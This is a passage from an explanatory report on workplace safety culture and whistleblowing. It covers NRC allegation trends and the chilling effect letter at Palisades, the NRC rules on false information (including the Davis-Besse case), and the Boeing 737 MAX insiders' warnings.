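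The subject of the allegations matters too. Ten reports that managers punish people for mentioning cracked pipes are a much more direct warning about the workplace than ten reports of cracked pipes, which may be better evidence about the pipes than about the managers.

### Why a surge or a silence can mislead

The number of allegations can rise or fall for reasons other than whether workers fear to speak. While builders were finishing two new reactors at the Vogtle site in Georgia, the NRC received 24, 38 and 28 onsite allegations about them in successive years. The number fell to five in 2023, as the project neared its end. Much of that drop probably happened because construction workers were leaving. One persistent worker can also file several allegations, and people may report more because they have just learned that the channel exists.

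More allegations can even be a good sign, if workers have become less afraid. The NRC treats a high count at one plant as a possible sign of fear. But in 2024, when the national total stayed well above its 2020 to 2022 level, the NRC concluded from allegation trends and inspections that workers were generally willing to raise concerns.

Having few allegations is harder to interpret. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had one onsite allegation from 2020 to 2024. Its workers may be satisfied with how their managers respond to concerns, or they may be too frightened to approach even the NRC. The NRC's formula only picks out sites with unusually many allegations, so the agency has to rely on routine inspections to find workplaces where people are too frightened to speak. In these inspections, inspectors interview workers and read company records.

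Comparing the number of concerns the NRC receives with the number the company's own employee concerns program receives can help find workplaces where people fear to speak. If workers bring many concerns to the program and few to the NRC, they probably trust the program. If the NRC hears about a problem that was never reported to the program, that is a warning sign for the company.

The method also needs a fairly large workforce. The NRC doesn't publish allegation counts by site for most users of radioactive material, because an employer with few staff could work out who had complained. It publishes counts for plants that process nuclear fuel, but none received enough allegations in 2024 to reveal a pattern.

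### Saint Lucie and Quad Cities

The NRC's site tables are inconsistent about what they count. *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*, which runs to January 2026, is limited to onsite sources by its heading. *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which runs to September 2026, has the same limit in a footnote but not in its heading. Many of its numbers are higher than the first table's, which would happen if it included other sources. A few are lower, so the NRC may also have corrected or reclassified some cases.

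The main figures below come from the January table and, for 2020 and 2021, from the NRC's report for 2024. Figures in brackets come from the September table, where it differs or is the only source.

| Year | Saint Lucie | Quad Cities | Palisades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 4 | 3 | 0 (1) |
| 2024 | 20 (21) | 11 | 2 (3) |
| 2025 | 2 (3) | 4 (3) | 9 (8) |
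| 2026, to September | (2) | (3) | (12) |

Saint Lucie therefore had 20 or 21 allegations in 2024, about five times as many as the year before on either count. Licensee employees made 75 percent of them. Contractors made 21 percent, mostly during outages, when a plant shuts down for refuelling and repairs and brings in extra workers. So temporary workers can explain only a small part of the increase.

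The allegations included ten concerns about a chilling effect, six about discrimination and five about the corrective action program. All three types of concern suggest that workers had lost confidence in how the company handled problems. Most of the chilling effect concerns involved the operations department, which runs the reactors.

The NRC could easily have missed the problem. In an inspection that finished in June 2024, its team interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, but nobody from operations. The team concluded that those interviewed felt free to raise concerns, though most hesitated to use the employee concerns program. A specialist in safety culture then led a separate evaluation of operations and found that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled work environment there.

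Like the NRC, the company's employee concerns program received more concerns from operations. But it received no discrimination concerns, while the NRC received three times as many as in 2023. Workers who thought the company had punished them apparently preferred to tell the NRC.

Quad Cities had similar numbers. Allegations rose from three to 11, and 73 percent of them came from licensee employees. However, only one alleged a chilled work environment, and that anonymous report was too vague for the NRC to evaluate. The other concerns followed no strong pattern, although security came up more often than other subjects in the first and last quarters. The company's own program also received more nuclear safety concerns than the year before, as one would expect if workers still trusted it.

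In late 2024, inspectors spoke to 179 people at Quad Cities, including security staff, in interviews and focus groups. They concluded that workers felt comfortable raising concerns. This is stronger evidence than the 12 interviews at Saint Lucie, though supervisors also took part, and some people may be less candid in a group.

The two cases support using the count to decide where to look. But the count can't replace the interviews, because a rule based on numbers alone would have classified both plants as chilled.

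### Palisades before its restart

Palisades is a single-reactor plant in Michigan. Its previous owner, Entergy, closed it in May 2022. Holtec International took it over to dismantle it but soon decided to restart it instead. No US reactor has yet returned to service after closing for decommissioning.

Allegations rose during the restart work. The January table lists nine for 2025, more than for any other operating reactor site. The September table lists 12 for the first nine months of 2026, again the most, though that figure may include allegations from people outside the plant. A restart brings in many extra workers, so the rise alone would not establish that anyone was afraid to speak.

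On July 20, 2026, the NRC began an inspection of Holtec under a procedure for following up concerns about whether workers feel free to speak. On October 13, it sent Holtec the *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026) with a letter in which it attributed the inspection to routine inspections "and other avenues". The letter did not mention allegations, but the NRC normally avoids telling a company that an allegation prompted an inspection.

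The three inspectors were the NRC's safety culture program manager, a reactor inspector and a senior resident inspector. They reviewed records, watched people at work and interviewed staff, and they finished on September 3. They found that most people at Palisades felt free to raise nuclear safety concerns. But the NRC concluded that the supply chain and quality assurance departments had a chilled work environment. Employees there hesitated to use all the available ways of raising a concern because they feared retaliation.

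The inspectors found no violation of NRC requirements and no significant safety problem at the plant. But they found that Palisades' leaders had missed warnings in the corrective action program, the employee concerns program and other sources. The company's actions up to then had not solved the problem in either department.

The NRC asked Holtec to tell the workforce about the letter and to have an independent organization evaluate the environment for raising concerns. The evaluators should have experience with nuclear workplaces and should speak to enough people, from a wide enough range of jobs, to support their conclusions. Before they start, Holtec should write a plan covering:

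- immediate steps to provide reassurance while the evaluation is under way;
- the evaluators' independence from the departments they examine;
- the possibility that other departments have the same problem;
- corrective actions, and how Holtec will measure whether they work;
- the effectiveness of the corrective action and employee concerns programs.

The NRC asked for the plan within 30 days, by November 12, and for a meeting about two weeks after receiving it. It is unclear whether Holtec met the November 12 deadline. By November 30 the company had loaded the reactor's fuel and closed the vessel, and the plant was in cold shutdown ahead of further tests, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Diya promised a continued focus on safety in that announcement but did not address the letter.

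The NRC told Holtec that it remained confident in the restart. It considered the problem isolated and noted that other people independently verify work, supervisors oversee it, and departments consult one another. It also found that staff followed procedures and understood their duty to stop and ask when unsure.

These safeguards would catch many errors, but some of the independent verification that reassured the NRC may depend on the people who were afraid to speak. At a nuclear plant, supply chain staff buy the parts, and quality assurance staff check whether parts and work meet requirements. A worker in either group can follow every procedure and still keep quiet about a supplier's suspicious certificate.

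Opponents of the restart saw the letter as one of several failures. Don't Waste Michigan, a campaign group, put a "Worker Big Chill" in the headline of its October 15 press release, alongside operator exam failures and a fuel assembly that had tipped over in the reactor. The Illinois watchdog group NEIS republished the release in *“Nuclear Amateur Hour” Results in Trifecta of Problems at Controversial Nuclear Plant* (2026) and called the NRC "seemingly co-opted". Gundersen, a former nuclear executive who has served as an expert witness on Palisades, wrote in *An Open Letter to the US Congress on the Current Crisis* (2026) that the agency had ignored or rebuffed his safety concerns for three years. His complaint is about how the NRC treats outside experts, so it adds little to the evidence about the two departments.

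### What a chilling effect letter can compel

The NRC called the Palisades letter a "Chilling Effect Letter" in a news release (NRC, 2026). The agency typically sends one when it concludes that workers are afraid to raise safety concerns and that corrective action is needed. It sent none in 2024, even though it had confirmed this problem at Saint Lucie.

Such a letter compels almost nothing by itself. The letter to Holtec "requests" each step and cites the 1996 policy statement and guidance from 2005, which describe what the NRC expects. Since no regulation directly covers a chilled work environment, the NRC could not cite Holtec for a violation merely because employees in two departments were still afraid to speak up.

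The letter can still put pressure on Holtec. It is public, and Holtec's answer is supposed to be public too. Employees who read the letter learn that the regulator took their fears seriously. Holtec also needs the NRC's goodwill. According to Don't Waste Michigan, the day after the letter the NRC approved the licence amendment that Holtec needed to retrieve the tipped fuel.

If requests fail, the NRC can fine a company for retaliating against a particular worker or make a restart conditional on reforms, as it did in its 1996 Millstone order. At Palisades, it only asked Holtec for an outside evaluation and did not make the restart wait for the results. This lighter approach is easier to defend for two departments than it would have been for the whole Millstone site, but Palisades could be running before anyone independent has established why those employees are afraid.

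### Whether workplaces improved afterwards

The best recent evidence comes from Saint Lucie, although it concerns inspections and the company's own measures, since the NRC sent no letter. Independent assessors examined the plant's safety culture in November 2024 and February 2025. In March 2025, NRC inspectors reviewed the assessors' results, interviewed 29 people, mostly from operations, and found no new safety culture issues. Allegations then fell to two or three for the year.

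Both results are encouraging, but neither shows that the operators now trust their managers. An inspection can find no new issues while an old one persists, and allegations can fall because people have given up on reporting. The share of operators who would now take a concern to their managers would be more convincing evidence, since most would not in 2024.

Inspectors who visited Quad Cities in late 2024 found that the plant had addressed the findings of an August 2023 inspection, which used the same procedure as the Palisades inspection. The plant had only three allegations in 2023, so the NRC evidently had reasons other than a high number of allegations to examine the workplace.

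Palisades faced similar concerns earlier, under Entergy. At a 2014 meeting, regulators cited a survey in which security officers said they feared retaliation if they raised certain concerns. Former workers accused managers of lying to the NRC about their attempts to fix the problem, as Michigan Public reported in *Former Palisades workers claim retaliation for raising concerns* (2014). The NRC spent much of that year checking whether the work environment had improved. Smith (2015) reported in January that the agency had rejected one officer's retaliation claim but was still at least a month from a conclusion about the wider workplace.

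The plant has a different owner in 2026 and different departments are in trouble, so the new finding does not mean that the old repairs failed. But the earlier dispute supports the NRC's request for independent evaluators. Even a sharp fall in allegations after the restart would be weak evidence of improvement at Palisades, because many of the temporary workers will have left. Interviews with the remaining supply chain and quality assurance staff would reveal more.

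## NRC rules against false information and deliberate misconduct

A false test record can violate NRC regulations, though fear among workers does not. In the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.9 requires companies to keep their information accurate, and 10 CFR 50.5 prohibits individuals and contractors from knowingly causing violations or submitting false information.

### What a company has to get right

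Section 50.9 of the NRC's regulations, *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), applies to licensees and licence applicants. Information they give the NRC must be "complete and accurate in all material respects", and so must any information that a law, an NRC regulation, an order or a licence condition requires them to keep. In the earlier example of the backup cooling valve, the log showed a test on February 12 that nobody had carried out. If NRC rules required the plant to keep that log, the false entry was a violation even if no inspector ever asked to see it.

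Information is material if it would tend to influence a reasonable expert at the NRC, whether or not it actually changed a decision. The commissioners set this standard in 1976, in a case about what a Virginia utility had told the agency about a geological fault at its North Anna site. They also ruled that an omission could count as a false statement, and that the utility could be held responsible for a false statement without having known it was false. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1978. Under this standard, the date of a valve's last test is usually material because reviewers use it to judge whether the valve will work, while a misspelled name in the same record usually is not.

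Section 50.9 doesn't mention intent either, so an honest mistake can violate it. Suppose workers inspect only 52 of the 60 supports on a pipe, but a clerk copies the total from the work plan and the company tells the NRC that all 60 were inspected. Nobody lied, but the NRC may let the plant keep running because it believes the other eight supports were inspected. If the rule covered only lies, companies would have less reason to check what they send.

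The rule also requires a company to volunteer information that it identifies as having a significant implication for public health and safety or for national security. The company must notify the NRC's regional administrator within two working days, unless another reporting rule already covers the matter. It violates this requirement only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so a manager who reads an alarming test result and never decides what it means may not have triggered the duty. An internal memo that calls the result a serious safety problem is therefore important evidence, and usually only insiders know that such a memo exists.

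These rules make an insider's task easier. Proving that a pipe is unsafe may take a worker months of engineering analysis, but showing a violation of these rules may only require comparing the company's letter to the NRC with the inspection record behind it. A material difference between the two is a violation whether or not the pipe is sound. Aircraft manufacturers came under stronger disclosure duties after 2020, and some recent AI laws restrict false statements by developers.

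Section 50.9 covers a false press release or a misleading answer to a journalist only if the company also gives the information to the NRC or has to keep it under NRC rules.

### What individuals can be punished for

Section 50.5 applies to licensees, applicants and their employees, and to contractors and suppliers who knowingly provide goods or services for the licensed activity. NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct by Unlicensed Persons* extended the rule to applicants for licences, among others. Under the current text, eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* (1998), these people may not do either of two things:

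- engage in deliberate misconduct that puts a licensee or applicant in violation of an NRC requirement, or would have done so if nobody had caught it;
- deliberately submit information that they know to be incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC.

The rule can apply even when the false information isn't given to the NRC. A technician who gives a supervisor an invented measurement can violate it, and so can a supplier who sends the plant a forged certificate. Without this provision, if a contractor deceived the company running the plant and that company passed the false information to the NRC in good faith, the NRC could cite only that company.

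The rule also covers people who didn't know about the NRC requirement, if they knew they were breaking a company procedure, instruction, contract or policy and their conduct put the licensee in violation or would have done so. For example, a welder who knowingly skips a check required by the plant's procedure can violate the rule without knowing anything about federal regulations.

### Deliberate acts, careless disregard and mistakes

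Section 50.5 does not cover careless disregard, the other form of wrongdoing, in which a person is recklessly indifferent to whether a requirement exists, what it means or whether it applies. Someone who is unsure whether a rule applies and goes ahead without asking can show careless disregard without knowingly breaking the rule.

The supervisor in the valve example could have made the same false entry in any of these states of mind:

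| What the supervisor did | The company under section 50.9 | The supervisor under section 50.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the test against the wrong valve by mistake | Violation, if the error is material | No violation |
| Signed without confirming the test, unsure whether the rules allowed this, and did not ask | Violation, which the NRC may treat more severely | No violation, because the act was not deliberate |
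| Signed knowing that nobody had done the test | Violation, which the NRC may treat more severely | Violation |

The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* describes a case that depended on this distinction. Trainee reactor operators had allegedly signed for control room watches they had not completed. Investigators did not substantiate deliberate falsification, but they found widespread misunderstanding of the requirements. The signatures could still have been inaccurate, and the NRC needs to know when a plant trains operators this way. But banning the trainees would have punished them for confusion that others shared.

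Insiders rarely know what a colleague was thinking. They are more likely to know facts that investigators use to tell a lie from a mistake, such as whether the colleague had been told that the test was missing, had received the procedure by email, or had asked someone to change the date.

### From an allegation to a sanction

As in the valve case, NRC staff have to tell the Allegation Review Board which requirement someone may have broken, and the agency's lawyers can review that legal basis. The commissioners must give guidance before the agency can fully investigate questions about someone's character or integrity that are unrelated to any violation, which protects people from open-ended inquiries.

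If the case goes ahead, criminal investigators interview witnesses and collect records. In fiscal 2025 the office's agents averaged nearly two decades of federal law enforcement experience. They promptly report any safety problem they find to the NRC's technical staff, so that repairs don't have to wait for the investigation to end.

The office opened 11 investigations of suspected material false statements that year, up from seven the year before. It closed 62 investigations of all kinds, each within 12 months. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) points out that the office left out a figure it used to publish, so it is unclear how many of the 62 confirmed wrongdoing.

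After the office informs the Justice Department of a substantiated case, the NRC's enforcement staff and lawyers decide whether there was a violation and whether it was willful. The NRC considers a violation willful if it was deliberate or committed with careless disregard.

The NRC can issue a notice of violation, which formally cites the breach and normally requires a written answer. It can add a fine of up to $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). It can also suspend or revoke a company's licence, order the company to change how it operates, or bar an individual from licensed work for a fixed period or permanently.

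For most violations at operating reactors, the NRC assigns a color from green to red based on the significance of the finding. It always handles willful violations under an older system of severity levels, from IV (least serious) to I (most serious), which lets it consider intent as well as physical risk. A color based on physical risk alone could make a faked valve test look trivial if the valve turned out to work. In July 2025, for example, the NRC cited one person under section 50.5 at Level III, according to its *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* (2025).

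### Davis-Besse

The best-known case of a plant misleading the NRC began in early 2001, when workers at a different plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around some of the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors how they had inspected their nozzles, and pressed the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by December 31.

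Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant in Ohio, was one of these. Its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait for the next refuelling in 2002 because an early shutdown would be expensive. In letters and meetings that autumn, it relied on inspections from 1996, 1998 and 2000 to argue that the plant could safely run beyond the deadline.

The company did not make clear how little those inspections had covered. Water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which leaves a crust when the water leaks and dries. At Davis-Besse the crust had hidden part of the lid from the inspectors' camera, which they could insert only through small openings near the edge. The plant had videotapes of the inspections and a photograph from April 2000 of rust-colored deposits that had flowed out of the openings. But according to a plant record from that year, workers had removed the deposits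 and seen no damage to the lid.

NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. They dropped it when the company agreed to stop operating the plant on February 16, 2002, several weeks before it had planned to refuel. In March, workers repairing a nozzle found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. Nobody was hurt, but the plant did not restart until 2004.

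In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history, and the company paid it. The violations included running the reactor with a leak in its pressure boundary and giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information. In January 2006 the company also agreed to pay $28 million to avoid criminal prosecution, including a $23.7 million penalty and $4.3 million for community projects. It accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC.

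Prosecutors also charged three people. Juries convicted David Geisen, an engineering manager, in 2007 and Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer, in 2008. Both received probation and fines. The jury in Geisen's trial acquitted a contractor who had helped prepare the letters.

Geisen was convicted in criminal court, but the NRC's ban on him was overturned. In January 2006 the agency barred him from licensed work for five years, effective immediately. A divided panel of NRC administrative judges overturned the ban in 2009, and the commissioners upheld the panel's decision the next year. Section 50.5 required the NRC staff to prove that Geisen actually knew the statements were false, and the panel found that they had not done so. His conviction did not prove that he knew, because the jury had been allowed to convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. By the time the panel ruled, he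 had served more than three and a half years of the ban.

The NRC tried to close this gap with *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014), which would have made deliberate ignorance a ground for acting against individuals. But the wording of section 50.5 still dates from January 1998, so a manager who deliberately avoids looking at the inspection tapes remains difficult to punish under it. The company is easier to punish, because under section 50.9 the NRC only has to show that the information was materially wrong or incomplete.

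A repair, not an allegation, revealed the hole at Davis-Besse. But an employee who compared the company's letters with the tapes in October 2001 could have reported a violation five months earlier, without knowing about the hole. The report would have reached the NRC while the agency was still deciding whether to let the plant run past the deadline.

### Recent enforcement

Most cases are much smaller. In one case from the NRC's fiscal 2025 report, a senior reactor operator at an unnamed nuclear plant deliberately put inaccurate documents into the corrective action program. Another operator had bypassed steps in a procedure, which investigators judged careless disregard, and a technician had failed to check and decontaminate exposed workers properly. The NRC identified six apparent violations, three of them involving wrongdoing.

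The company and the NRC settled the matter through mediation, which ended in a confirmatory order that made the company's commitments legally binding. The NRC is itself a party to this kind of mediation, unlike the kind it offers to workers who complain of retaliation. The NRC also sent notices of violation to the two operators, who had since left their licensed positions. Reactor operators hold personal NRC licences, so the agency can cite them directly for careless disregard, which section 50.5 does not cover.

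The inaccurate documents were in the company's own system for fixing faults. A false entry in that system can hide a fault from the people who should repair it. It can also keep the NRC from intervening, because the NRC normally leaves problems in that system to the company. A worker who knows the entry is false can give the NRC a reason to intervene.

The NRC can also bar contractors' employees from licensed work. Two employees of one contractor pleaded guilty to falsifying calibration records for equipment used to test parts at nuclear plants. In January 2024 the NRC barred one for five years and the other for two, according to Morgan Lewis. A plant that relied on the equipment could have reported false results without knowing it.

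According to its enforcement report for 2025, the NRC took 71 escalated actions, which are for more serious violations. The totals below come from Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* and, for 2024, also from the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2024*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated enforcement actions | 73 | 71 |
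| Notices of violation with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
| Total proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |

Users of nuclear materials, such as hospitals and industrial radiographers, accounted for 46 of the 71 actions in 2025, operating reactors for 23, and fuel facilities for two. The NRC issued a notice of violation without a fine in 56 cases. It proposed fines in 12 cases, none against a reactor licensee, and only two of those cases involved willful conduct.

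The NRC regards the high share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it gives companies credit for finding and correcting their own violations. This policy is reasonable for honest mistakes, since a company that expects a fine for every error has a motive to hide errors. But the fines are too small to deter a large company by themselves. All the fines in 2025 added up to less than the maximum for one violation on one day, and to about one twenty-seventh of the Davis-Besse fine. An order, a long shutdown or a criminal case is a greater threat to a reactor owner. Individual employees have more to fear from the NRC than companies do, because even a short ban can end a career.

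### The 2026 rewrite

The NRC is revising much of its rulebook under a presidential order, but its published summaries do not mention a change to section 50.5 or 50.9. Section 50.5 still had its 1998 wording on June 10, 2026. eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, an equivalent accuracy rule for plants licensed under a newer procedure, was still in force on August 13.

The summaries can't rule out a smaller amendment. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) lists several proposals that would change Part 50 of the regulations, which contains both rules. In the September letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the NRC for a complete list of the requirements it is changing or removing, with a justification for each.

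The rewrite could still narrow section 50.9 without changing its wording. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the NRC wants to reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping and update the rules on reporting defects and non-emergency events. Section 50.9 covers information that a company gives the NRC or has to keep. If the NRC stops requiring a particular test log, an accidental error in that log will no longer violate the rule unless the company sends the information to the NRC. Section 50.5 could still apply to a technician who knowingly gave the plant false test results, as long as the results were material to the NRC. But a worker who found the false log would have to show that someone had lied, whereas today it is enough to show that the log is wrong.

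## What happened to the Boeing whistleblowers' allegations, 2019 to 2024

Workers at Davis-Besse found the damage before anyone was hurt, but the FAA learned how Boeing had misled it about the 737 MAX only after two of the aircraft had crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. Flight-control software called MCAS reacted by repeatedly pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

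John Barnett's retaliation case against Boeing ended without a ruling. Six other insiders at Boeing and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, made the allegations below. Only Ed Pierson and Curtis Ewbank raised theirs before the crashes.

| Insider | Allegation | First told | What others confirmed | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Pierson, Boeing | Tired workers, schedule pressure and rising defects at the 737 factory | Head of the 737 program, June 2018 | The backlog and heavy overtime, but no link to the crashes | A link to the crashes was unfounded |
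| Curtis Ewbank, Boeing | Managers rejected 737 MAX safety features over cost and pilot training | His managers, by 2015 | Emails show that training counted against one feature | Boeing sometimes refused changes over cost, schedule or need |
| Sam Salehpour, Boeing | Crews forced 787 and 777 sections together | His managers, about three years before he went public in 2024 | Earlier 787 gap defects, but not his claim of danger | The 787 claims were inaccurate |
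| Sam Mohawk, Boeing | Boeing lost defective 737 parts and hid others from the FAA | Boeing | Unclear | Boeing was reviewing the claims |
| Joshua Dean, Spirit | Wrongly drilled holes in 737 pressure bulkheads | Spirit managers, October 2022 | The defect, which Boeing disclosed in August 2023 | Spirit disputed a lawsuit that used his account |
| Santiago Paredes, Spirit | Frequent fuselage defects and pressure to report them less precisely | Spirit managers, by February 2022 | Quality violations at the same factory in a later period | Spirit disputed the same lawsuit |

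### Warnings inside Boeing before the crashes

Ewbank was an engineer who worked on flight deck warnings and how pilots should respond to them. He and several colleagues wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a backup for the tubes on the nose that normally measure an aircraft's speed. If the tubes fail, a computer estimates the speed from other data, including GPS and the angle of the wing to the air. Boeing's 787 already had it.

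The main obstacle was pilot training. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 firm orders, at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions. In a 2013 email, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably jeopardize the training goal, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

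Ewbank left Boeing in 2015 in protest, though he later returned. He said in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) that his manager had told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Keith Leverkuhn, the former head of the MAX program, told House investigators that he had not heard of the synthetic airspeed proposal until the press reported it. He said Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not need them.

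Whether synthetic airspeed would have prevented either crash is uncertain. Ewbank argued that its monitors detect false angle readings and keep other systems from using them. If Boeing had connected similar monitors to MCAS, they might have stopped it from reacting to the bad sensor. The House committee made a weaker claim, that the loss of the backup speed might have given the Lion Air pilots another clue. Another clue might not have helped the Ethiopian pilots, who correctly diagnosed the problem and still crashed.

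Pierson warned about how Boeing built the aircraft. He was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where late parts had left unfinished 737s standing outside while Boeing raised production from 47 to 52 aircraft a month. He testified in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019) that the number of jobs behind schedule rose to more than ten times the normal level and that recorded quality problems increased by over 30 percent. On June 9, 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program, that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He recommended stopping the line so that workers could safely finish the aircraft standing outside.

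Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule. When the two met on July 18, Pierson said the military would stop work under such conditions, and by his account Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organization. Campbell promised to look at overtime and have engineers and quality staff analyze the risk. Pierson retired on August 1 and knows of no action on his recommendations. Boeing's Renton factory built both of the aircraft that later crashed, and apparently did so shortly after his warnings.

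After the Lion Air crash, Pierson tried for weeks to reach the Boeing staff who were helping the investigators, then wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2018. Boeing's lawyers spoke to him several times in January. On February 14, one of them told him that the company's data contained no sign of hidden quality or safety problems. Five days later, Pierson wrote to the whole board and asked it to pass his concerns to the FAA and the accident investigators. He had received no answer when the second aircraft crashed.

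Boeing therefore had Pierson's warning more than four months before the first crash, but the FAA had not received it from him before either crash. He had taken it to the one executive who could stop the line, as a conscientious manager might, and then to the chief executive and the directors, but all of them had a reason to keep the factory running.

### Whether the FAA heard about MCAS in time

No insider report about the weaknesses of MCAS is known to have reached the FAA before the Lion Air crash. Several people inside Boeing knew enough to make one, including some who represented the FAA in Boeing's delegated unit.

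Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, in a different position, made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several occasions on which unit members learned something important about it:

- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four unit members knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
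- In June 2013, a unit member agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Minutes of the meeting warned that calling it new might lead to more certification work and more training.
- In December 2015, a unit member asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS.
- In June 2016, after a test flight, a unit member raised concerns about false sensor readings and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted the concerns, and the member did not take them to the FAA.

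The unit member who raised concerns in 2016 identified the central technical problem in both crashes more than two years before the first. This person already had an official link to the FAA, so another hotline would not necessarily have helped. They probably saw the problem as an engineering question that colleagues had settled rather than misconduct to report. The committee accepted that not all of these omissions broke FAA rules, and Boeing had no obligation to share the simulator result. An engineer who went to the FAA would also have had weaker legal protection than today, because AIR21 did not yet cover manufacturers directly.

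In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later, the company's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with Forkner's request.

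A report to the right office might have changed the design. Joe Jacobsen, then an FAA safety engineer, told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that six to eight of the agency's experienced engineers would have spotted the flaw if Boeing had briefed them. Jacobsen said this with hindsight, but a member of Boeing's own unit had already asked about the single sensor in 2015.

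The second crash came four months after the first, and by then the FAA knew that MCAS had played a part in the first. After the Lion Air crash, Ewbank began writing down what he remembered of the MAX's design. He sent the statement to Boeing's internal ethics investigators on April 29, 2019, seven weeks after the second crash. Pierson knew nothing about the design of MCAS.

### What officials and Congress did with the early warnings

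Two days after the Ethiopian crash, Pierson told Boeing's board he would go to the authorities. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, interviewed him by telephone in June 2019, after months of delay. In August it told him his concerns fell outside its role in the MAX investigations. On September 17 his lawyers wrote to the FAA, which logged the letter as a hotline report.

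At a House hearing in December 2019, members of both parties pressed the FAA's Administrator to interview Pierson and inspect the factory. The FAA then spoke to him for three hours, about five months after his lawyers' letter. That wait was more than twice as long as the FAA's 2022 rules normally allow for a whole hotline investigation. The FAA also interviewed more than a dozen people at Renton, but the employee at the top of Pierson's witness list was still waiting for a call at the end of August 2020.

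The evidence supports Pierson's description of the factory much better than his suspicion about the crashes. In September 2018, the Seattle Times reported that about 31,000 jobs at Renton were behind schedule and that some staff had worked nine weekends in a row. However, the House committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to either crash. Boeing called any such link "completely unfounded", according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower*.

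Pierson's main argument was that angle sensors rarely fail, yet two new aircraft from the same factory had faulty ones within months. The Lion Air case fits this argument poorly, because the sensor that gave MCAS false readings on the fatal flight was a refurbished replacement from an older 737, which a mechanic had installed shortly before the crash. Pierson pointed out that the sensor it replaced had also been faulty. That earlier fault is a fair reason to examine the factory's work, but it could not have caused the false readings on the last flight.

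Muilenburg told the House committee that Boeing had looked into Pierson's concerns, added quality checks and reported back to him. Pierson said he never received any such report. Muilenburg conceded that Boeing had not slowed production when Pierson asked.

The House investigation lasted 18 months and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and information from numerous whistleblowers. The records were essential for investigating MCAS because the people who had questioned its design in 2015 and 2016 had not come forward publicly. But some of the best evidence about the delegated unit was an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which a whistleblower provided. In it, 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. When asked about the survey, Muilenburg emphasized that 97 percent understood the process for reporting such pressure.

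The Senate Commerce Committee's investigation relied more directly on insiders. Its Democratic staff interviewed seven named whistleblowers from Boeing, the engine maker GE Aviation and the FAA, and published their accounts in December 2021. Much of the report therefore depends on the reliability of these witnesses, though some supplied documents and others independently described similar pressures. Richard Kucera, who led part of GE's delegated unit, said the company threatened to fire him after he identified 20 to 30 discrepancies in a new engine. The FAA's 2021 inquiry into Boeing's unit also found that 35 percent of respondents had concerns about undue influence.

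One of the seven, the senior Boeing engineer Martin Bickeboeller, had complained to the FAA in 2014 that a 787 supplier was delivering sections that did not meet requirements. The FAA confirmed his allegations and had Boeing follow a corrective action plan. In January 2020 he said the problems persisted, and in October 2021 he filed another complaint about repeat violations. His case is a reason not to assume that a problem has been fixed once the regulator has confirmed it.

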